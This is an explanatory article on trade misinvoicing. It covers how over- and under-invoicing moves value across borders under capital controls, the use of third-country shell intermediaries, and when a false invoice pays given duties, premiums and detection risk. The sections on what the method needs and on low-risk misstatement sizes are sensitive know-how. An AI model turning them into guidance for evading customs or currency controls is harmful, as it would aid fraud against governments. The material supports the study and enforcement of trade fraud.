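# Trade Misinvoicing: How False Prices Move Value Across a Controlled Border

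## What is trade misinvoicing?

Trade misinvoicing is the deliberate misstatement of the price, quantity or kind of goods on documents shown to customs. Some traders do it to pay less duty or to collect export subsidies. Others do it to get around capital controls, which limit how much money residents may move abroad or bring in, and at what exchange rate. The goods are usually real and pass through an ordinary port or border post in full view of officials.

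### An ordinary shipment

A manufacturer in one country sells 1,000 electric fans to a wholesaler in another at $20 each. The manufacturer issues an invoice for $20,000 and declares that value to its own customs authority when the fans leave. When they arrive, the wholesaler declares them to customs in the importing country, with the same invoice as evidence. The wholesaler's bank sends $20,000 to the manufacturer's bank.

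One sale has now left four records, two at customs and two at banks. In a legal trade, all four match one another and the true value of the goods, according to the World Customs Organization's *Illicit Financial Flows via Trade Mis-invoicing* (2018), a study prepared for the G20 governments. Misinvoicing occurs when the importer, the exporter or both falsify what they tell customs. The two customs records differ if only one of them lies, but match if they agree on the same false information beforehand.

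The declared value matters first because most duties are a percentage of it. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*, which governs customs valuation, sets the value of imported goods at the price "actually paid or payable", with additions for items such as royalties and selling commissions. Officials normally take that price from the invoice. In many countries, they value more than 90 percent of imports this way, according to the World Customs Organization.

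Suppose carrying and insuring the fans costs another $1,500. The FOB value (free on board, the value at the exporting port) is $20,000, and the CIF value (cost, insurance and freight, the value on arrival) is $21,500. The WTO agreement lets each country choose whether to charge duty on freight and insurance. Most do, though the United States and South Africa do not. A 10 percent duty on the CIF value is $2,150. If the wholesaler shows customs a false invoice for $12 a fan, the CIF value drops to $13,500 and the duty to $1,350.

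No international rule governs the value an exporter declares. Each country sets its own rule, and governments use the figure mainly for statistics. Two honest declarations of the same consignment can therefore differ because only one includes freight, or because the importing country has added a royalty that the exporter did not have to declare.

Under capital controls, the invoice also determines how much foreign currency the traders may hold. The wholesaler takes it to the central bank or an authorised commercial bank, which sells the wholesaler $20,000 at the official exchange rate because that is the debt shown on the invoice. An exporter in a country with such controls often has to surrender its foreign earnings, which means selling them to the authorities at the official rate. The export declaration shows how much it must surrender.

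Such controls tend to create an unofficial market, where people who cannot get dollars from the bank pay more for them. The parallel premium is the percentage by which the unofficial price exceeds the official one. If a dollar costs 10 pesos at the bank and 15 on the street, the premium is 50 percent. A wholesaler who inflates the fan invoice from $20,000 to $30,000 can buy an extra $10,000 at the official rate. In *Illicit Financial Flows, Trade Misinvoicing, and Multinational Tax Avoidance*, Forstater (2018) gives the example of fraudsters in Venezuela who used inflated import invoices to get cheap dollars from the state currency agency. She adds that business people in China have overpaid for imports to build up savings abroad.

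The customs post and the currency counter are both gateways, or permitted crossing points where someone records and checks each transaction. Misinvoicing depends on the gateway staying open, because the trader wants, and gets, an official stamp on a false figure.

### The four types

A trader can over-invoice or under-invoice either imports or exports. Over-invoicing means declaring a value above the actual sale price, and under-invoicing means declaring one below it.

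| | Over-invoiced | Under-invoiced |
|---|---|---|
| **Import** | Buy more foreign currency than the goods cost and send the excess abroad; reduce taxable profit at home | Pay less customs duty and value-added tax |
| **Export** | Claim larger export subsidies or tax rebates; bring in money of doubtful origin as if customers had paid it | Keep part of the foreign earnings abroad, away from surrender rules and tax; get round export restrictions |

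These are only the usual purposes, and the same false figure can serve different ones. The WCO describes a case in which the importer and exporter of frozen pork both declared too high a price. The payment matched the pork's real value, so no extra money went abroad. The importer used the high declared price to avoid a duty meant to protect domestic farmers from cheap meat. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, warns against treating every over-invoiced import or under-invoiced export as capital flight. He regards under-invoicing of imports as probably the most prominent type, since it cuts the trader's bill at once and customs may find the true value hard to verify.

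Not everyone agrees on which of the four types count as illicit financial flows, meaning cross-border transfers of value that are illicit in their origin, transfer or use. Global Financial Integrity, a research group that did much to popularise both the term and the study of misinvoicing, sorts the types by direction in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports take money out of a country, while under-invoiced imports and over-invoiced exports bring it in. The WCO does not count plain duty evasion as a flow. If the wholesaler declares $12,000 to customs but pays the manufacturer the full $20,000, the right amount of money has crossed the border for the fans, and $800 of duty has gone unpaid. The WCO's reading seems better for that case. The term "illicit financial flow" does fit a wholesaler who pays only $12,000 and so receives $8,000 of value in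 the form of fans.

### False quantities, false goods and no goods

Declared value is price multiplied by quantity, so a trader can reach the same false total by misstating the quantity instead of the price. The wholesaler who wants to declare $12,000 could report 600 fans at $20 instead of 1,000 at $12. An official who compares the unit price with the prices of other fans will find nothing wrong, but one who opens the container and counts will find more fans than declared. Forstater notes that large misstatements of quantity are very easy to detect by inspection, while small misstatements of price are hard to detect without detailed knowledge of the market.

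Misclassification means deliberately declaring goods as a different product. Because tariffs vary by product, a trader can avoid duty by entering highly taxed goods under an exempt heading, without falsifying their total value. This also distorts trade records. Madagascar exempts fertilizers, books and some cereals from tariffs and value-added tax. Nitsch reports a study by Chalendard, Raballand and Rakotoarisoa which found that the country's recorded imports of these products well exceeded what its partners recorded sending. Much of the apparent over-invoicing of fertilizer and books was presumably other merchandise declared under a false name. Traders also misstate destinations, usually to get round sanctions on a particular country.

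The most extreme form of misinvoicing is to invoice shipments that never took place. *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering*, part of a British government handbook, describes a case in which the suspects acted as both buyer and seller and drew up invoices and purchase orders for goods that did not exist. Such "phantom" shipments need not involve a foreign partner. In a WCO case where no money crossed a border, a trader bought small, valuable goods free of value-added tax by promising to export them, filed an export declaration, and then sold them at home at a price that included the tax. In the early 1980s, Turkish exporters also declared exports that had not happened in order to collect government incentives.

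### Smuggling

A smuggler in the ordinary sense avoids customs and leaves no record. Nitsch excludes completely hidden trade from the study of misinvoicing because the methods for detecting misinvoicing work only when there is a declaration to examine. Customs administrations make a similar distinction. The WCO's *Revenue Programme* lists the smuggling of highly taxed goods such as alcohol, tobacco and fuel separately from "commercial fraud", which includes undervaluation and misclassification.

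Legal definitions of smuggling can overlap with misinvoicing. The Kenya Revenue Authority's glossary entry *Smuggling* (2018) defines the offence as importing or exporting goods with intent to defraud the customs revenue or to evade a prohibition or restriction. That wording does not require the goods to be hidden. Forstater gives the example of a trader who ships 20 kilograms of gold and declares 5. By Nitsch's test this is misinvoicing, because a record exists and states a false quantity. Under the Kenyan definition it is also smuggling if the trader intended to defraud the revenue or evade a restriction. For anyone studying trade figures, though, the record matters more than the legal label, because the exporting country's statistics will show 5 kilograms of gold, whereas a wholly concealed shipment would not appear in them at all.

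### Transfer pricing

Large companies often sell goods and services to their own subsidiaries, and setting the prices for these sales is called transfer pricing. The term is neutral, according to a section the OECD contributed to the WCO study, because a transfer price may be appropriate, mistaken or fraudulent. For tax purposes, most countries require companies to use the arm's-length price, which is the price unrelated parties would agree on for the same transaction. Often no unrelated parties have made the same transaction, so the company has to estimate the price, and reasonable people can reach different estimates.

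Customs law takes a similar approach. Under the WTO agreement, buyer and seller count as related if, for instance, one controls the other or the same person holds 5 percent or more of the voting shares of both. Customs cannot reject their price just because they are related. It must examine the circumstances of the sale and accept the price if the relationship did not influence it. Customs must also accept the price if the importer shows that it is close to what unrelated buyers paid for identical or similar goods at about the same time.

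This leaves room for a company to choose a defensible price that also suits it. A mining company might sell copper to its own marketing subsidiary in a low-tax country, which resells it to smelters. Forstater puts the usual margin for such a subsidiary at 2 to 4 percent of the commodity's value, or as much as 6 percent if it takes possession of the metal or bears more of the risk. The company chooses 4 percent because each extra point leaves more profit where the tax is lower. This is not misinvoicing, because the invoice shows the price that the subsidiary pays, the relationship is on record, and a tax inspector can open the file and argue for 2 percent. Australia's tax authorities challenged BHP Billiton over a marketing charge of this sort. A company that loses such a dispute over what a service was worth may owe more tax, but it has not hidden a transfer. It would be misinvoicing if the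 papers described a service that no one had performed.

A sale can be dishonest even when the declared price is the price paid. In a steel case in the WCO study, the exporter was a shell company belonging to the importer, and the two declared the same inflated price to their respective customs authorities. The importer paid that price into accounts held by the exporter's shareholders. As one of those shareholders, the importer then withdrew the excess little by little in hundreds of visits to cash machines in the importer's home country. The two customs records matched each other and the bank records, even though part of the payment was not for steel. To discover this, an investigator would have needed to know either what the steel was worth or who owned the exporter.

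The difference between transfer pricing and misinvoicing is therefore whether the sale is described honestly, which the price alone will not always show. An extreme price between related companies is good reason to suspect a disguised transfer, but a price within the normal range is little evidence either way.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines trade-based money laundering as disguising the proceeds of crime and moving value through trade transactions, to make the money look legitimate or to finance further crime. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), which the FATF wrote with the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, stresses that the purpose is to move money and that the goods are only a means. Trade-based money laundering is thus defined by where the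 money came from, unlike misinvoicing, which depends on what the trade documents state.

Misinvoicing and trade-based money laundering can each happen without the other. A wholesaler who over-invoices fans to send honestly earned savings abroad breaks the currency rules but has no criminal proceeds to disguise. In the opposite case, the FATF and Egmont Group describe criminals who feed cash into a legitimate importing business without otherwise changing its trade, so every invoice may be accurate. This second case is hard to reconcile with the WCO study, which calls trade-based laundering a subset of illicit flows through misinvoicing. *Wrap-up of the WCO Conference on illicit financial flows and trade mis-invoicing*, in the organisation's own magazine, WCO News, is more careful and treats misinvoicing as one mechanism that launderers can use.

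### How the study began

Every international sale should appear twice in trade statistics, once as an export and once as an import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics, and the difference between them, after any adjustment for freight and insurance, is the value gap. Ndikumana (2016), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries*, traces the idea of comparing them to Ferraris, who proposed in 1885 that the exports country A reports sending to country B should match the imports B reports receiving from A. In practice, the two figures often differed. The economist Oskar Morgenstern later took up the comparison as part of a wider inquiry into the reliability of economic data, and Carton and Slim (2018), in *Trade misinvoicing in OECD countries*, credit the standard approach to his 1950 work.

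Two countries' records of the same trade can differ because of bookkeeping errors or deliberate misinvoicing. Jagdish Bhagwati's 1964 article "On the Underinvoicing of Imports" gave economists a reason to suspect misinvoicing. He found that in Turkish trade, products facing high tariffs showed substantial under-invoicing compared with products facing low ones. There is no particular reason to expect bookkeeping errors to follow that pattern.

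## How does a false price move value across a border?

In an ordinary sale, goods go one way and an equal value of money goes the other. If the buyer and seller put a false price on the invoice and the payment follows the invoice, the goods and the money are no longer equal in value, and the difference crosses the border as part of the sale.

Suppose an importer in a country with capital controls buys a machine from a foreign supplier for $1.0 million. The importer also wants to hold $0.3 million abroad, which the controls forbid, so the two firms agree on an invoice for $1.3 million. The example ignores freight and insurance.

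### An over-invoiced import

The supplier ships the machine and declares it to its own customs authority at $1.3 million. The importer shows the invoice to its bank, which sells it $1.3 million in foreign currency and sends the money to the supplier. When the machine arrives, the importer gives customs the same invoice. The supplier keeps $1.0 million and transfers $0.3 million to an account that the importer controls abroad. *Trade Mispricing and Illicit Flows* (Nitsch, 2010) describes the same last step, in which the trading partner has instructions to deposit the balance in a foreign account.

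| | What their records show | What their records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Importer** | A machine bought for $1.3 million | The account abroad |
| **Importer's bank** | An invoice for $1.3 million and a transfer of that amount | Anything the supplier does with the money |
| **Customs, importing country** | One machine, as described, at $1.3 million | The price the firms really agreed |
| **Customs, exporting country** | One machine, as described, at $1.3 million | The price the firms really agreed |
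| **Supplier's bank** | $1.3 million received, and later $0.3 million sent elsewhere | The reason for the later transfer |
| **Supplier** | A sale of $1.3 million, and a payment of $0.3 million under some name such as "commission" | The importer's ownership of the account that received it |

The documents agree because everyone copied the figure from the same invoice. An official who checks the customs declaration against the bank transfer is in effect comparing the invoice with itself. The payment is also genuine, since the bank sent $1.3 million and the supplier received it. The only revealing entry is the later transfer of $0.3 million, which is in the books of a foreign company and a foreign bank. Neither normally has a duty to enforce the importing country's controls.

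The supplier ends up with its normal price. The importer has exchanged $1.3 million at home for a machine worth $1.0 million and a $0.3 million deposit abroad, so it has lost nothing. Its country has given up $1.3 million in foreign currency for $1.0 million of machinery, and the country's trade statistics count the full amount as imports. If the account abroad belongs to a director rather than to the firm, the director has also taken $0.3 million from the other shareholders.

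Banks seldom know enough to question the price. Most trade is on open account, meaning the exporter ships the goods first and the importer pays later, usually within 30 to 90 days. The FATF and Egmont Group cite an estimate by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, that open account makes up about 80 percent of the trade that financial institutions process. In such a sale, a bank does little more than transfer the payment. In a documentary collection, the exporter's bank forwards the shipping documents to the importer's bank with a request for payment. Bank staff handle these documents but do not necessarily verify them.

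If the supplier declared the true $1.0 million to its own customs authority, the two countries' statistics would differ by $0.3 million. Global Financial Integrity calls declaring the same false price in both countries "same invoice faking" and acknowledges that its comparison of trade records cannot detect it.

### The other three types

An exporter who wants money abroad can under-invoice. For example, it sells a machine for $1 million but writes the invoice for $700,000. The foreign buyer sends $700,000 to the exporter's bank at home and pays the other $300,000 into the exporter's account abroad. The exporter's bank and the customs authority both have $700,000 on file. Patnaik, Sen Gupta and Shah (2011) point out in *Determinants of Trade Misinvoicing* that under-invoiced exports and over-invoiced imports both leave domestic firms in control of hard currency overseas.

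An over-invoiced export brings value into the country. The exporter invoices the $1.0 million machine at $1.3 million. No independent buyer would overpay by $0.3 million from its own funds, so the exporter has to supply the extra, for example from money it already holds abroad. It can give the money to the buyer, or to a broker who adds it to the buyer's payment. The full $1.3 million then enters the country as sales revenue. An exporter who only wants a larger export subsidy can declare $1.3 million and collect $1.0 million. No extra value then crosses the border, but the payment the bank records doesn't match the price declared to customs.

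The supplier of an under-invoiced import still wants its full price. Suppose the importer declares the $1.0 million machine at $0.7 million. If its bank will release only the amount on the invoice, the importer has to pay the remaining $0.3 million by another route. Without currency controls, it could send the whole $1.0 million through the bank, but anyone who compared the transfer with the customs declaration would see the difference.

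The source of the hidden payment determines whether any net value has moved. An importer with savings abroad can pay the supplier from them, which brings $0.3 million of foreign wealth into the country as machinery. An importer without such savings has to get the money out of the country, perhaps as cash or through hawala, a system in which a broker takes money in one place and a partner elsewhere pays out the same amount. FATF (2026) reported that some underground banking and hawala schemes had laundered more than €500 million within a few months, although that figure covers criminal money in general, not importers settling invoices. If the $0.3 million leaves the country, it offsets the extra machinery that came in, and the country is in the same position as after an honest sale, except that the importer has declared a lower value for duty.

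The importer can also make up the difference by overpaying for something else. Suppose it buys two machines from the same supplier, each worth $1.0 million, and the supplier invoices one at $1.3 million and the other at $0.7 million. The bank sends the correct total of $2.0 million, so neither side owes the other anything and no money stays abroad, even though both invoices are false. This could suit an importer whose two machines face different rates of duty. Over- and under-invoicing by different firms also cancel out in national totals, so Patnaik and colleagues expect those totals to understate the gross amount that misinvoicing moves.

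Sometimes the supplier never collects the missing $0.3 million because it wants the importer to have it. *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering* explains that a buyer can resell under-invoiced goods at the market price and keep the difference. Value enters the country this way, as it does when the importer pays the missing amount from savings abroad.

### The general rule

When the buyer pays the declared price through the bank, the payment equals the declared price times the quantity, while the goods are worth the true price times the quantity. Subtracting the worth of the goods from the payment gives:

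**value moved = (declared price − true price) × quantity**

A positive result means value has left the buyer's country, and a negative result means value has entered it. Over-invoicing therefore moves value in the direction of the payment, and under-invoicing moves it in the direction of the goods. The table applies the rule to a machine worth $1.0 million.

| | Declared minus true value | Direction | How the parties settle the difference |
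|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-invoiced import** | +$0.3 million | Out of the importing country | Supplier credits the importer's account abroad |
| **Under-invoiced import** | −$0.3 million | Into the importing country | Importer pays the supplier from money abroad |
| **Over-invoiced export** | +$0.3 million | Into the exporting country | Exporter funds the buyer's overpayment from money abroad |
| **Under-invoiced export** | −$0.3 million | Out of the exporting country | Buyer pays into the exporter's account abroad |

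If both firms use the same false invoice, an over-invoiced import in one country is also an over-invoiced export from the other, and the same holds for under-invoicing. In that case, the four types describe only two kinds of false sale.

When the quantity is also false, the value moved is the declared price times the declared quantity, minus the true price times the true quantity. A wholesaler who declares and pays for 600 fans but receives 1,000 has brought in the value of the other 400, even though the unit price is correct. Value can also move when the price and quantity are both correct. The British handbook describes criminals who present invoices for one shipment to several banks, each of which pays. If two banks each pay $1.0 million for the same $1.0 million machine, the second $1.0 million has left the country with no goods in return.

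The net value that leaves a country through an import is all the money sent from that country to pay for it, including hidden payments, minus the value of the goods that arrive. For the importer who sends $0.7 million through the bank and $0.3 million through hawala for goods worth $1 million, the net outflow is zero.

Because the rule multiplies by quantity, a small false margin on a large trade can move as much value as a large margin on a single sale. An importer who buys six $1.0 million machines and over-invoices each by 5 percent also moves $0.3 million abroad. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade Misinvoicing* describes misstatements of only 5 to 10 percent as especially low-risk for the trader, partly because many countries try to clear goods quickly.

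### Invoicing through a third country

In the scheme described so far, the supplier must give its own customs authority a false figure and send money to an account without asking about it. Many suppliers would refuse, but the importer can avoid needing their help through re-invoicing, which uses an intermediary, typically a trading company that the importer secretly owns in a third country. The company buys the machine from the supplier for $1.0 million, sells it to the importer for $1.3 million and keeps the difference. The machine goes straight from the supplier to the importer, and only the paperwork passes through the third country.

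The supplier now declares $1.0 million, receives $1.0 million and may not know that anything is wrong. Customs and bank records both show $1.0 million in the exporting country and $1.3 million in the importing country. The WCO notes that comparing the customs declaration with the payment therefore reveals nothing in such cases. An investigator would need to compare the two countries' declarations or know what the machine was worth.

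Global Financial Integrity illustrates the arrangement with an Indian importer who buys $1 million of used cars from an American exporter. An intermediary in Mauritius raises the invoice to $1.5 million, pays the exporter $1 million and diverts the remaining $0.5 million to the importer's offshore account. The group's method would detect a gap between the Indian and American records and correctly count $0.5 million as an illicit outflow from India. The gap would not show where the money was, because the comparison is with the United States, where the exporter received only the real price.

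LeBlanc, in *Trade Misinvoicing, or How to Steal from Africa*, describes an export of Zambian copper worth $1.0 million. The exporter sets up an anonymous shell company in Switzerland and sells it the copper for $0.6 million. The shell company resells the copper to the real buyer in the United States for $1.0 million, and the cargo travels directly from Zambia to the buyer. Zambian officials receive an invoice for $0.6 million, and the other $0.4 million stays in Switzerland. According to LeBlanc, many firms that offer re-invoicing charge only about 2 percent of the profits they shift, which would be $8,000 here.

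The Zambian invoice is accurate in a narrow sense, since the shell company did pay $0.6 million. But the exporter has falsified the buyer's identity by presenting its own company as an unrelated customer, and anonymous ownership hides the connection. If the tax authorities knew of it, they could use the arm's-length price instead of the $0.6 million, under a principle that Zambia adopted in 1999. They could also ask what the Swiss company had done to earn 40 percent of the copper's value, far more than the usual margin for a marketing subsidiary.

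LeBlanc argues that re-invoicing has made bribery at the docks largely unnecessary, because the trader changes the price before the goods arrive. This is plausible for a trader whose papers are in order, but LeBlanc gives no evidence of how many traders still bribe officials.

An intermediary is not proof of fraud. Trading houses buy and resell goods as a legitimate business, and *A look offshore* (Dragomirescu-Gaina and Elia, 2022) points out that two honest firms may settle through a third country because both have their headquarters there or prefer the same bank. These honest uses make fraudulent ones harder to notice. According to the FATF and Egmont Group, accountants, auditors and legitimate traders may not question an unrelated third party in a payment.

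### What the method needs

The true price must be hard for an outsider to know. A machine built to order is ideal, because perhaps only the two firms know what it should cost. According to the FATF and Egmont Group, the goods that suit money launderers include those with wide pricing margins and those that customs officers find difficult to examine. They found examples ranging from precious metals to second-hand textiles. Refined copper seems a poor choice, since commodity exchanges publish its price every working day. An official who looked it up would notice that LeBlanc's exporter had sold at a 40 percent discount. The example shows how the accounting works, but a real copper exporter would probably choose a smaller discount or misstate the weight or grade.

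The trader also needs a counterparty it can trust. After the bank transfer, the supplier holds $0.3 million that belongs to the importer under an agreement no court is likely to enforce. If the supplier keeps the money, the importer can hardly complain to the authorities. Common ownership removes this risk, and the British handbook notes that colluding buyers and sellers often work for subsidiaries of the same parent company. The owners may not need to settle the difference, because one subsidiary gains whatever the other loses on the sale.

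Separate firms do have to settle, usually through an account that the home authorities cannot inspect. Dragomirescu-Gaina and Elia looked for traces of such accounts by combining estimates of misinvoicing for about 160 countries over two decades with Bank for International Settlements data on cross-border deposits and loans. They found that residents held more wealth in offshore centres such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Hong Kong when misinvoicing in their own country was more common. Tax planning by multinational companies did not appear to explain the pattern. The data compare national totals and do not link individual sales to individual accounts, but the association is what one would expect if traders were settling false invoices offshore.

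The association was especially strong for under-invoiced exports of natural resources, many of which have published prices, which suggests that the method doesn't need a secret price. Dragomirescu-Gaina and Elia found that their results came mainly from less-developed countries, autocracies and resource-rich countries, and they suggest that governments there often lack the capacity or the will to stop the practice. A published price does little to prevent misinvoicing if nobody compares it with the invoice, or if the people who should compare them are profiting from the sale.

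### Comparison with breaching the border

The importer could instead have smuggled $0.3 million in banknotes across the border, but would have had to avoid the gateway or hide the money from the officials there, and a single search would have exposed it. An inspector who opens the crate holding the over-invoiced machine will find the machine described on the invoice, with the right weight and serial number. Only the price is false. The sender and receiver are real, the shipment is lawful, and the bank has made an authorised payment.

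Inspecting the machine cannot directly reveal that price, because the two firms set it by agreement and it depends on all their other dealings, including a transfer made weeks later in another country. Officials can estimate what similar machines cost, but an unusual price may have an honest explanation, such as a discount or a special feature. This makes a false price harder to prove than the smuggling of undeclared banknotes.

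More barriers to capital would not stop the importer, who sends money out through the channel left open for trade payments. Patnaik and colleagues therefore treat misinvoicing as part of a country's *de facto* capital account openness, meaning how freely capital moves in practice whatever the law allows. They argue that, to the extent misinvoicing is feasible, a country that opens to trade has no choice about opening to capital. The size of a firm's trade still limits how much it can move this way. A firm that imports $1 million of machinery a year cannot plausibly use it to send $5 million abroad, and someone with savings but no goods to trade must first find a trader willing to help.

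## When does a false invoice pay?

An importer who declares a $1.0 million machine at $1.3 million pays duty on the extra $0.3 million but can also buy that many more dollars at the official exchange rate. An importer who declares the same machine at $0.7 million saves duty but has to find $0.3 million elsewhere to pay the supplier. Which false price is profitable, if either, depends mainly on how the duty rate compares with the parallel premium.

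### Bhagwati's condition

An importer who under-invoices avoids duty on the hidden part of the price, but has to buy the currency for that part at the parallel rate. Under-invoicing therefore pays only if the duty rate is higher than the parallel rate's premium over the official rate. Bhagwati made this comparison in his 1964 article on Turkish imports.

Bhagwati (1978), in *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control*, restates his comparison of Turkey's import records for 1960 and 1961 with the export records of Italy, Germany, the United States, France and the Netherlands. In some categories, Turkey's figures were too low for statistical differences to explain. Duties in those categories ranged up to 30 percent and were rarely below 10 percent, while the premium, according to official observations, had rarely exceeded 15 percent. The gaps were in manufactures, especially machinery, whose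 true price is hard for customs to check. Bhagwati concluded that under-invoicing caused most of the gaps. The two ranges overlap, so under-invoicing might not have paid on a product with a 12 percent duty. Official observations are also an uncertain guide to prices in an illegal market.

In the machine example, suppose the exchange rates are the earlier 10 pesos to the dollar at the bank and 15 on the parallel market, a premium of 50 percent. Customs charges a 5 percent duty on the declared value, converted at the official rate. For each extra dollar on the invoice, the importer pays 10 pesos to the bank and 0.5 to customs, so a dollar abroad costs 10.5 pesos instead of the 15 it would cost on the parallel market. Moving the full $0.3 million abroad this way costs 3.15 million pesos instead of 4.5 million, a saving of 1.35 million.

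Under-invoicing this machine would be a mistake. The importer would avoid paying 3.15 million pesos to the bank and customs, but would spend 4.5 million on the parallel market to pay its supplier. At higher duties the comparison changes:

| Duty | Cost of a declared dollar | Cost of a hidden dollar | Profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 10.5 pesos | 15 pesos | Over-invoicing |
| **50%** | 15 pesos | 15 pesos | Neither |
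| **80%** | 18 pesos | 15 pesos | Under-invoicing |

In general, let *e* be the official rate, *d* the duty rate and *v* the premium. A declared dollar costs *e*(1 + *d*) and a hidden dollar costs *e*(1 + *v*). The official rate cancels out, which leaves:

**under-invoice imports if d > v; over-invoice them if v > d**

An importer that pays its supplier from savings abroad still bears the premium, because it could have sold those dollars for 15 pesos each.

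The condition assumes that the bank and customs see the same figure. If they never compare documents, the importer can show the bank an invoice for $1.0 million and customs one for $0.7 million. It can then buy all the foreign currency it owes its supplier at the official rate, so any duty makes under-invoicing profitable.

Import quotas create a similar incentive. A quota makes a product scarce and raises its price at home, so anyone who can bring in more of it earns a profit comparable to a saved duty. In the countries Bhagwati studied, duties above 100 percent were relatively rare, but quotas often had the effect of a duty that high. Governments also tended to limit import licences by value, so importers could bring in more goods by understating prices. A $2.1 million licence covers two machines at their true price of $1.0 million each, or three at a declared price of $0.7 million each.

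### Exports

An exporter under capital controls has to sell its declared earnings at the official rate of 10 pesos per dollar, but any dollars it leaves off the invoice are worth 15 pesos each. If the government also pays a 20 percent subsidy on declared exports, a declared dollar earns 12 pesos, so an exporter who hides $300,000 gives up 3.6 million pesos and gets 4.5 million.

With a 60 percent subsidy, a declared dollar would earn 16 pesos. The exporter could then buy dollars at 15 on the parallel market, bring them in as false export earnings and make a peso on each. If *s* is the subsidy rate, the condition is:

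**under-invoice exports if v > s; over-invoice them if s > v**

An export tax counts as a negative subsidy. A 10 percent tax leaves the exporter with 9 pesos from each declared dollar, so under-invoicing would pay even without a premium.

Biswas and Marjit, in *Interpreting Trade Statistics in Regulated and Deregulated Markets*, use this comparison to analyse devaluation. If the government devalues the official rate from 10 pesos to 12 and the parallel rate stays at 15, the premium falls to 25 percent. An exporter with a 30 percent subsidy now earns 15.6 pesos on a declared dollar instead of 13, so it switches from under-invoicing to over-invoicing. An importer who pays a 30 percent duty switches from over-invoicing to under-invoicing, because a declared dollar now costs it 15.6 pesos.

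Recorded exports therefore rise and recorded imports fall, even if the same goods cross the border as before. Biswas and Marjit warn that official statistics can show exports responding to a devaluation when actual exports have not changed.

### Profit tax

An importer can normally deduct the cost of its goods from its taxable profit, so a higher invoice also lowers its tax bill. Buehn and Eichler's *Uncovering Smuggling* includes this effect in a model of all four types of misinvoicing.

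Over-invoicing can pay even without a premium on the dollar, as in a country with no currency controls where a dollar costs 10 pesos everywhere. If the duty is 5 percent and the profit tax is 25 percent, an extra dollar on the invoice costs the importer 10.5 pesos, but deducting that amount saves it a quarter of the cost in tax. The importer therefore pays about 7.9 pesos for a dollar abroad that is worth 10. Over-invoicing the machine by $0.3 million gains it about 0.64 million pesos.

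In this example, the duty would have to reach 33 percent before the gain disappeared. That figure depends on favourable assumptions: the importer pays no tax on the money abroad and can deduct the machine's whole cost at once instead of over several years. Nitsch considers the method reasonable only for goods that are largely exempt from import taxes.

With a profit tax rate of *τ*, Buehn and Eichler's conditions are:

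| | Under-invoicing pays if | Over-invoicing pays if |
|---|---|---|
| **Imports** | (1 − τ)(1 + d) > 1 + v | (1 − τ)(1 + d) < 1 + v |
| **Exports** | (1 − τ)(1 + s) < 1 + v | (1 − τ)(1 + s) > 1 + v |

Setting *τ* to zero gives the simpler conditions above. A profit tax makes over-invoicing more attractive to importers and under-invoicing more attractive to exporters, and can reverse the earlier results. With a 50 percent premium and an 80 percent duty, the importer gained by under-invoicing, but a 25 percent profit tax cuts the cost of a declared dollar from 18 pesos to 13.5, so over-invoicing pays instead. With the same tax, exporters would gain from over-invoicing only if the subsidy exceeded 100 percent, rather than 50.

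Ecuador has no parallel premium of this kind because it adopted the US dollar as its currency in 2000. Chalendard (2016), in *Shifting-Profits through Tax Loopholes. Evidence from Ecuador*, calculates that income tax and compulsory profit-sharing together took 33.7 percent of a company's profit there in 2013. A foreign parent that overcharged its Ecuadorian subsidiary for goods would avoid both on the money it moved, but would pay tax on that money at home. According to Chalendard, this is profitable only if the difference between the two countries' tax rates exceeds the taxes on the import.

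For a German parent, the difference was 18.7 percentage points. Ecuador's duty on most capital goods and raw materials was 0 or 5 percent, so overpricing a machine could pay. The duty on most consumer goods was 20 to 30 percent, so overpricing them would lose money under Chalendard's condition. If the subsidiary could also deduct the duty from its profit, as Buehn and Eichler assume, the break-even duty would rise to about 28 percent. Ecuador also charged 5 percent on money leaving the country, which reduced the gain unless the importer could claim the charge back.

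### The chance of being caught

The conditions so far give the profit on each false dollar if nobody notices. Braga de Macedo (1987), in *Currency Inconvertibility, Trade Taxes and Smuggling*, traces the treatment of risk to a 1764 analysis by the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who considered smugglers with a fixed chance of losing their goods. Smuggling breaks even when one plus the duty rate equals one divided by the chance of success. At a 25 percent duty, the smuggler has to get through four times out of five to break even.

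Braga de Macedo adds the premium to the cost of the goods, since the smuggler must pay for them with parallel-market currency. With an 80 percent duty and a 50 percent premium, the smuggler needs a 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 83 percent, chance of success to break even. If the premium is higher than the duty, smuggling does not pay even when success is certain.

A trader who misinvoices can also choose how large a lie to tell. Buehn and Eichler assume that larger misstatements are more likely to attract notice, and that the probability of detection rises faster and faster as the misstatement grows. They also assume that detection is more likely for cheap, bulky goods than for small, valuable ones such as jewellery. The penalty may be a fine or the earnings lost in prison. The trader chooses the misstated amount, *S*, that gives the highest value of:

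**expected profit = gain per dollar × S − probability of detection × penalty**

The best *S* is where one more false dollar adds as much to the expected penalty as to the gain.

Suppose the probability of detection is *S*², where *S* is the misstatement in millions of dollars, and the penalty is 7.5 million pesos. A misstatement of $0.1 million has a 1 percent chance of detection, and one of $0.3 million has a 9 percent chance. The importer with a 5 percent duty gains 4.5 pesos on each false dollar, so its expected profit in millions of pesos is 4.5*S* − 7.5*S*². This is highest when *S* is 0.3, which gives the $1.3 million invoice. If the government doubles the penalty, the most profitable *S* falls to 0.15. If it raises the duty to 20 percent instead, the gain per false dollar falls to 3 pesos and the most profitable *S* falls to 0.2.

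A penalty fixed in pesos deters less when the currency falls. If the official and parallel rates double to 20 and 30, the gain per dollar doubles, and so does the best *S*.

Buehn and Eichler conclude that financial incentives determine whether a trader over-invoices or under-invoices, while detection and punishment affect only the amount. This follows from how they model risk. In the example, the first few false dollars carry almost no risk, so a small false entry is always profitable, however severe the penalty. If customs instead had a 20 percent chance of exposing a false invoice of any size, the expected penalty would be 1.5 million pesos. That is more than the 1.35 million the importer gains from hiding $0.3 million, so the importer would do better to be honest or to hide considerably more.

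The risk may also differ between imports and exports. Bhagwati argues that customs officers in developing countries watch imports more closely, because governments there have traditionally taxed a much wider range of imports than exports. Someone who wants to move money abroad might therefore under-invoice exports rather than over-invoice imports, even when the gain is similar.

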